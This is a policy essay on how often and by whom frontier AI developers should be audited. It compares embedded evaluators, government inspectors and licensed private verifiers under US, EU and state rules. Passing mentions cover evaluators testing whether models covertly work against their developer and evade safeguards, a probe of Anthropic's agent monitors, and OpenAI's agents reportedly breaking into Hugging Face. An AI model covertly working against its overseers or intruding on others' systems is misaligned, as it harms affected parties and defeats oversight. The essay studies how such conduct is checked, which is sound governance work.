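Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries. A formal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting, and it occupies both the auditors and the people they audit. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious failure, when repeated checks can show whether the fix has lasted. Harrington's watched group works similarly.

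Triggered audits take place after particular events rather than on a schedule. The most obvious trigger is the release of a new model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties before release, according to the technology news site The Decoder. His model was the US aviation regulator, and he wanted a government agency to be able to block a dangerous release. If auditors also checked before each release whether the developer had followed its own framework, every skipped test would be subject to an audit. In the running example, where the penalty is ten times the gain, that would deter the developer even if auditors found and reported only slightly more than one violation in ten.

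If only a model's release triggers an audit, a developer can use the model internally for months before the audit happens. A capability threshold can cover this period, because a model may cross one during training. However, the developer usually runs the tests for this, so testing late or carelessly delays the audit. An incident is harder to overlook, but an audit triggered by one comes too late to prevent the harm.

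Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review after such an event takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. It also makes demands on staff who may still be dealing with the incident. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has yet agreed how large a change to an AI system should require a new assessment. Without a clear rule, a developer could release many small updates and never trigger an audit. A fixed maximum interval between audits would limit how long it could avoid one.

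The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines triggers and fixed intervals. As published in July 2025, it requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have grounds to believe that the framework or their adherence to it has become inadequate. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In addition, they must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

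These deadlines mostly apply to the developer's own work, and an outside evaluation of a model is not an audit of compliance. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code requires each signatory to assign responsibility for providing assurance about its risk management, but lets the signatory choose who does the work. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the Code without an outside audit of its compliance.

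### Continuous monitoring and the assurance levels

In continuous auditing, software checks a company's controls all the time. It might raise an alert when someone switches off a safety filter or opens a protected file without permission. According to Gomez and colleagues, this reveals problems within hours or days and saves staff from collecting the same logs for every audit. However, the system is expensive to build, gathers sensitive data in one place and must itself be audited. It is also the least mature of the options they consider. It works best for technical controls, since software can record that a manager approved a release but can hardly detect whether the manager had read the test results.

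Brundage and colleagues propose matching each audit method to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would assess governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. Each certificate would state the model version and safety settings it is based on, and would expire or be reviewed once these changed materially. This would make customers and regulators less likely to rely on an outdated audit.

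Their four AI Assurance Levels show how the length of an audit relates to its depth.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years, ongoing | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
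| 4, very high | Continuous verification | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the second level, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and interview staff across departments. At the third, they can examine any area of concern and follow major decisions as the company makes them. The fourth adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records. Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become achievable by mid-2026. They thought that, with heavy investment, the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, though they called both dates uncertain.

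A developer could repeat a first-level audit every quarter for about $1.2–2.4 million a year, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. A second-level audit could still be running when the next quarterly one was due, so frequent audits at that depth or deeper would in effect keep auditors at the company continuously.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed such an arrangement on 12 September 2026. He pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

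Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are allowed to publish their findings, subject to narrow redactions. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, but their work is at an earlier stage and their access is more limited.

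OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations, each with a defined task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
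- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These pilots are further from continuous auditing than the word "embedded" suggests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The work starts in early December, so it should end in mid-January, and a fuller assessment is intended for early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Under the formula, a violation that starts after one team leaves continues at least until the next team arrives, and OpenAI has not committed to a maximum gap between teams.

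Continuous audits have precedents in older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and supervisors keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself makes the comparison with banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour in time.

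The most important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement with its evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A voluntary arrangement can still shorten violations that the developer does not know about, since the developer has reason to want those found. It is a weaker deterrent against deliberate violations, because a company planning a serious one could first narrow the evaluators' access, although doing so might alarm the public.

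### What frequent auditing costs

Audits can take staff time away from safety work. If each audit took up three weeks of a safety team's time, yearly audits would use 6% of its year and quarterly audits 23%. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" and of interviews and document requests that divert people from safety work. Automated records can reduce this load, as can giving evaluators standing access, which lets them read documents and attend meetings without asking staff to prepare anything. But auditors still need staff to explain things, and a developer that audits every area every quarter may end up with worse safety than one that audits a few areas often.

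Auditors who stay at a company may also grow too close to its employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about evaluators who have a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see employees as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Such familiarity would lower the reporting probability r.

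An auditor's closeness to the developer would have to lower r, the share of findings reported, a great deal to cancel the benefit of frequent audits. If a distant auditor comes yearly, finds half of all violations and reports all it finds, violations last 18 months on average. An embedded team that checks each area quarterly with the same skill does equally well if it reports only 31% of its findings. This assumes a team that keeps quiet about a violation in March might still report it in June. If friendship or gratitude makes the team excuse the same practice every time, the violation continues however often they check.

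METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can work repeatedly for one company and still criticise it. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, yet METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's next report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR wrote that review as an outside organisation, so it is weaker evidence that sharing an office is harmless. Companies and evaluators can also take precautions. The METR team at Anthropic works separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and evaluators could rotate, as bank examiners do.

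Rotation needs more qualified people, and they are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. More money may not solve the shortage quickly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but training someone to question a frontier developer's engineers takes longer than raising funds.

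A small team can be present all year and still rarely visit each part of the company. If it divides the developer's work into 26 areas and spends two weeks on each, it returns to each area only once a year, so T is still twelve months for a violation confined to one area. Unlike a yearly visitor, however, the team can change its plans when an employee mentions a problem or a monitor raises an alert. Small teams can also discover a lot when they focus on a narrow question. In early 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

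Scarcity also makes it tempting for governments and companies to replace one deep audit with several shallow ones. The benefit depends on how much less a smaller audit detects. If a yearly audit finds 90% of violations, and each quarter of the work contributes equally and independently to that figure, four separate audits of a quarter the size would find 44% each. The average duration of a violation would fall from 7.3 months to 5.4. If the yearly audit finds only half of violations, the same division reduces the average duration only from 18 months to 17.4. Some problems also take months of concentrated work to uncover, and the smaller audits could miss them entirely.

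The investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows that a fast review can be shallow. After the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examined what had happened. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

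Supporters of frequent auditing can accept that quick reviews don't replace deep ones. Brundage and colleagues propose combining the two. Monitoring and quick reviews would catch sudden changes, while auditors would still spend months testing whether the company's documents match what its staff do. Using both costs more than using either alone, so the savings have to come from covering low-risk areas less often.

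## The case for government inspectors

More frequent audits raise only the audit rate (q), whereas the choice of auditor can change the share of findings reported (r), the penalty (F) and d. The strongest argument for government inspectors is that they can raise both r and F, because the body that makes the finding can also impose the penalty.

### Independence, access and sanctions

A developer cannot dismiss a government inspector or hire a more lenient one next year, and the inspector's salary does not depend on the findings. The inspector's agency may also have the power to fine the developer or suspend a model. A private auditor has to pass its findings to someone with that power, who may not act on them.

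In the running example, a developer gains $10 million from a violation and faces a penalty of $100 million. A private auditor who finds 80% of violations and reports half of those needs an audit rate of 25% to deter the violation. Suppose that government inspectors also find 80% of violations but report all of them, and that their agency can also suspend the model, which costs the developer another $100 million. The rate needed falls to 10 / (0.8 × 1 × 200), or 6.25%. On these generous assumptions, inspectors who found only 20% of violations would deter as well as the private auditor at the same audit rate.

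The less skilled inspectors would do worse than the private auditor with violations the developer has not noticed. With yearly audits, such a violation would last 54 months on average under the inspectors and 24 months under the auditor. An agency's technical skill therefore matters most for accidental failures.

Legal powers can also help inspectors detect violations. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that companies currently grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and Tabassi are former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US standards institute NIST. An inspector with statutory powers can demand records without the company's consent. However, a statute could give private auditors the same right, so this is partly an argument for legislation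 rather than for government inspectors specifically.

Classified information is harder to share. An auditor who knows how foreign intelligence services steal software can better judge whether a developer's security would stop them. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sharing some of the benefit by having people outside government write the tests and a small group with clearances use intelligence to improve them.

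### Two proposals for the United States

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the most detailed plan for government inspection, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would examine every such developer from the outset.

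Its examiners would judge separately whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. A developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, so the first judgement is of limited use without the second. ARI would eventually let licensed verifiers help with the first but would never delegate the second, because that judgement shapes future rules.

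Federal teams would test models, and a standing oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer's practices. These checks might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the developer had done nothing about it, or that the developer never ran the tests it had promised. Reviews would follow a schedule, and an incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra one.

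Only the government could impose binding consequences. Senior officials named in the statute could halt development or deployment in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Passing an examination would not protect the developer from lawsuits, so liability would remain part of F.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares a government body with licensed verifiers and does not choose between them. The government body would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Sexton sees clear lines of responsibility and easier access to classified information as its main advantages. He also warns that government agencies are slow and that the White House might interfere. Verifiers might work faster, but the developers would pay them, and a badly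 designed system could lead them to approve models without real scrutiny.

Sexton's account also shows that hiring private auditors does not take politics out of enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary, a political appointee, could then suspend the model. The bill did not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

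### What government bodies can do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that break the rules or refuse access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

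The Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, and the Commission decides when to use its powers. This makes the Commission more like the police in Tsebelis's model than an inspector committed to an audit rate. The fines it can impose are large, but they will do little to deter developers who expect it to investigate rarely.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with developers and has no direct regulatory powers, but it has found weaknesses that matter to them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its US counterpart, CAISI. These findings are good evidence that a government body can have technical expertise. However, developers have invited AISI's tests and can learn from them, and they might cooperate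 less with an inspector who could fine them.

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had them with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists no power to compel access or punish a developer. The tasks it lists include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the same small office tests American models and defends their makers from foreign regulation.

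More direct evidence suggests that CAISI's budget is smaller than the $15 million a year Sexton gives. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two years before. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave the same figure in November and put it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

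Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing each of five frontier developers once a year would take at least half of the budget. Third-level audits of all five, at an assumed $3 million each, would cost $15 million. CAISI also studies foreign models and develops testing standards, so it could not spend the whole budget on audits. The $100 million a year that Sexton recommends would pay for standing teams at all five companies.

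By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table, and MeriTalk describes the fourth.

| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside developers | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
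| MONITOR Act | Licensed verifiers | Withhold the approval a model needs for release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed verifiers | Block dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Make release depend on following its recommendations, unless the review runs late |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to ARI's plan. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

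### Why a public inspector might stay silent

A public salary does not guarantee that an inspector reports everything. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) sets out the standard model of this problem. Applied here, the government (the principal) relies on an inspector (the supervisor) for information about a developer (the agent). The inspector can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Since the developer will pay to hide damaging evidence, the government must make reporting worth at least as much to the inspector as the developer would pay for silence.

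With a penalty of $100 million, the developer in the example would pay up to $100 million to stop a report. Doubling the penalty doubles that amount. The heavy fines that Becker recommended therefore make it harder to keep inspectors honest, so raising F may lower r.

Secret payments are risky and awkward to make, so only part of what the developer spends reaches the inspector. If the developer had to spend $5 for every $1 of benefit to the inspector, a reward of $20 million would be enough to secure the report. But a job offer is legal and may cost the developer nothing, because an experienced inspector is worth hiring anyway. An inspector who hopes for such an offer might go easy on the company without any agreement between them. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict moves between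 examiner and developer jobs in both directions.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995) adds the inspector's effort to the problem. In their model, an inspector monitors a factory's pollution and may accept a bribe not to report it. Tougher penalties for bribery can have unwelcome effects if they are still too weak to stop it.

Raising the penalty for inspectors who take bribes can weaken deterrence, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose an inspector who takes a bribe expects to lose the equivalent of $2 million through possible dismissal and prosecution, and the developer would pay up to $100 million. If they split the difference, the bribe is $51 million. If the government raises the inspector's expected loss to $20 million, the bribe rises to $60 million. The developer then pays more when caught, which helps deterrence, but the inspector's net gain falls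 from $49 million to $40 million, which weakens the incentive to look for violations. If the detection rate fell from 80% to below 68% as a result, the tougher penalty would deter developers less than the old one.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that a government should aim to eliminate bribery. But an honest inspector on a fixed salary still has little reason to search beyond a checklist. A bonus for each violation found would encourage effort but also false alarms.

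Tirole's reasoning applies to private auditors too. A developer that pays its auditor does not need a secret bribe, because it can legally reward or punish the auditor by renewing the contract or letting it lapse. Government inspectors have an advantage because the law can forbid nearly all payments to them from the developer. The main remaining risk is that the prospect of a later job with the developer will influence them.

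### Staff, pay and speed

Critics doubt that agencies can attract people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues want an industry of private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports.

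ARI would use the special hiring and pay rules of the national laboratories. Kratsios prefers "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a time. These tours would quickly bring in current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to a developer has the incentive that worried Tirole. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers, scholarships in return for public service and rules on conflicts of interest, to make evaluation a profession rather than a step towards a job at a developer. Their approach would protect r better, but it would take years to produce experienced staff.

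Private auditors recruit from the same small pool of experts as government inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster to set up than a private industry built from scratch, and more independent. ARI expects agencies to run short of capacity before expertise. As the number of developers and models grows, the government could keep its expertise but probably could not examine everything continuously.

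Review deadlines make this shortage more serious. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release it if the government didn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that another framework with a deadline would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, the government would have about 17 models to review each year. Reviews of 60 days each would keep nearly three teams busy all year, and several releases in the same month would require more teams.

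Removing the deadline would protect the review but let an understaffed agency delay releases indefinitely. Sexton warns that the US drug regulator can take years to act. Hiring more staff would ease both problems, and fees on developers could pay for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, under which charter fees on AI companies would fund a new federal authority.

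If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.05% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. Nguyen and colleagues object to letting industry money influence safety standards, and they compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A compulsory fee fixed by law is less dangerous than a fee that a developer can withdraw from an auditor it dislikes, but an agency whose whole budget came from five companies might still hesitate to put one of them out of business.

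### Political control

CAISI's recent history is the strongest reason to distrust government inspectors. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the center had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

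The government also suspended a model without a systematic evaluation. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that effectively cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton says the order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and called officials who had taken no part in earlier testing. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the suspension but had little influence on the decision.

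Political control can therefore lower r, when superiors suppress a finding, and it can make F arbitrary. A favoured developer may expect leniency after a serious violation, while one that has quarrelled with the administration may be punished even if it complies. Punishing companies that comply weakens deterrence in the same way that false alarms do.

Supporters of government inspection reply that officials already exercise this power and that a statute would constrain it. CAISI had neither legal independence nor enforcement powers when the White House intervened. ARI would tie the agency's decisions to criteria set in law and have courts review emergency orders quickly. These safeguards protect developers from excessive punishment better than they protect the public from leniency. A court can overturn an order to suspend a model but can seldom make an unwilling agency inspect thoroughly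 or impose a fine.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single inspection body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Classified work also makes it harder for the public to tell whether inspectors are doing their job. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing unclassified ratings, giving developers confidential findings and restricting only the details of dangerous capabilities.

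Many supporters would accept private audits if the government oversaw them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. ARI would go further. In the second phase of its proposal, the government and a licensed verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each area of risk. In the third, the government would assign a second verifier instead of examining every area itself, but would still carry out a share of examinations. A marked difference between two reports would prompt a review, so a verifier that hid a violation would risk being contradicted by the other examiner. An agency would also find it harder to suppress a finding that a private auditor had made too.

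## The case for private auditors

A private auditor can afford scarce specialists without waiting for a legislature to approve the money. It also doesn't answer to a minister or president who might want to suppress a finding. Supporters therefore want the government to set the goals and oversee the auditors, while private organisations carry out the audits.

### Public goals, private methods

In 2019 Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide which outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, describes a later version by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who calls it private governance and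 likens it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which developers who opt in earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

One argument for this division of labour is that technical rules go out of date faster than legislators can rewrite them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, for leaving the methods to licensed verifiers. An applicant for a licence would submit its methods and a plan for keeping them current to the Commerce Department, which would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. King expects the market for verifiers to attract former engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and staff of governments'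 AI safety institutes.

Competition between methods is attractive because nobody yet knows the best one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Several verifiers using different methods are less likely to miss the same problem everywhere than one agency using the same tests. But competition improves methods only if the buyer wants better ones. King writes that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Speed and price are much easier to compare than rigour, though, and a developer with something to hide may prefer an incompetent verifier.

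The developer's interests match the auditor's when a failure is accidental. A developer usually wants to hear about a failure it did not intend, and it can act as soon as the auditor tells it, even if nobody tells the government. The earlier comparison with government inspectors assumed that a private auditor reported only half its findings, which left an unnoticed violation in place for 24 months on average. If every finding leads to a repair, violations last nine months on average when an auditor comes yearly and finds 80% of them at each audit, and four and a half months when the auditor comes every six months.

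Private auditors may also make findings harder to suppress. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers publish a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days, and state attorneys general could request the reports. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company would find it more awkward to block these reports than to tell its own testers to stop publishing.

Some demand for audits could arise without any law. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who wants private auditors to work under public oversight, expects large businesses to ask for audits of the models they buy. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that he also sees insurers and investors as possible sources of pressure. The businesses buying models would mostly want to know that a model works and will not harm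 them. They have less reason to pay for checks on a danger that would mainly affect other people.

### Audits by any competent outsider

US lawmakers have developed two versions of private auditing. In the simpler one, a developer hires any qualified outsider to check whether it keeps its own promises. In the other, the developer must hire a licensed verifier, who also judges whether the promises are good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, compares independent verification to crash-testing a product, as opposed to auditing whether a company kept its word.

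Illinois was the first state to require the simpler kind of private audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires yearly audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

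The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security reasons, however, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the premises without copying them. This makes it harder to compare records from different departments, which is how an auditor would notice that a document had been changed.

The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. Under the text as engrossed, a stage before final passage, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and may keep the redactions even if they ask for the report. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, but it decides,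 at least at first, how much of the criticism the enforcers read.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's frontier AI law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties to follow a safety framework and have a yearly audit apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a first fine for breaching them is less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue. A developer could easily lose more than that if customers react badly to a published audit report.

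The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly compliance audit in nearly the same words as the Illinois law. It improves on that law by requiring developers that redact a published document to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

King calls this kind of audit a much lighter task than judging the framework itself. He compares it to a professor checking that an essay answers the question before weighing the argument. The comparison suits an audit of documents, but an auditor who has to find out whether staff ran a test, and whether anyone changed the results afterwards, has a much harder job.

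### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's second kind of check applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would retain a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether its framework, management and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Judging this is much harder than checking whether a company ran a test, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

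The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer would have no formal opportunity to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about the findings, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. If a verifier concluded that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a verifier's findings.

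The consequences of a bad report are less clear. A developer would face daily fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports, but having safeguards that the verifier considers inadequate is not a listed violation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a serious weakness short of that might bring only bad publicity, unless later regulations required the developer to correct it. In the basic model's terms, the bill does more to raise the reporting probability (r) than the penalty (F).

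The requirement to use a licensed verifier covers only developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. King points out that a research company with little revenue could therefore spend far more than $10 billion without needing a verifier. He would apply the requirement to any developer that exceeds either threshold.

The bill has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees the same day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December. The bill was still a proposal in early December, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to Rep. Lori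 Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers and is aimed at laws such as Illinois's SB 315.

California regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. A law firm's summary on Mondaq explains the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. From 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they audit an AI system's compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client during the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of designated verifiers, who must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report yearly on their methods and funding.

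An audit's main legal benefit to a California developer is that, if someone sues over harm done by a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. LawAI's August essay describes SB 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded developers from liability. The law that Newsom signed offers much weaker protection, which is better for deterrence because a full shield would have lowered F for the developers that had found a lenient verifier.

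| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, from registered auditors |
| Who pays | Developer, whatever the result | Developer, whatever the result | No rule in the bill | Whoever orders the audit |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months | No duty to have one |
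| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems | The same, unredacted | By agreement |
| Who reads the report | State and public, redacted | Commerce Department in full; public, redacted | Commerce Department in full; public, redacted | The client |
| What may follow | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fine of up to $1 million a day | Fines for obstruction; suspension if a risk is imminent | Use as evidence in a lawsuit |

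Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved much of the timetable up to 2027. It also gave state officials until 16 November 2026 to advise on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier developers and having them check developers' safety frameworks. Other states are moving more slowly. LawAI reports that Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

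The largest developers have voluntarily promised the Trump administration to hire auditors. On 3 December 2026 officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, an agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 January 2027 they also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing a deadline, and no rules on what the auditor may see or who will read its findings. Four weeks is little time to choose an auditor and agree on its access to closely guarded software. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract for a superficial review.

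### Paying auditors to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of a regulatory market to show how paying private auditors for each violation they find can fail. Such payment seems sensible because an auditor who finds nothing earns nothing.

In the model, each private regulator (here called a verifier) decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. Investing costs 1 unit and raises the share of unsafe companies it catches from zero to 60%. Companies race to bring a new AI system to market, and one that neglects safety works faster but risks a disaster. A verifier that catches an unsafe company slows it down. Most importantly, companies see how good their verifier is before they decide how safe to be.

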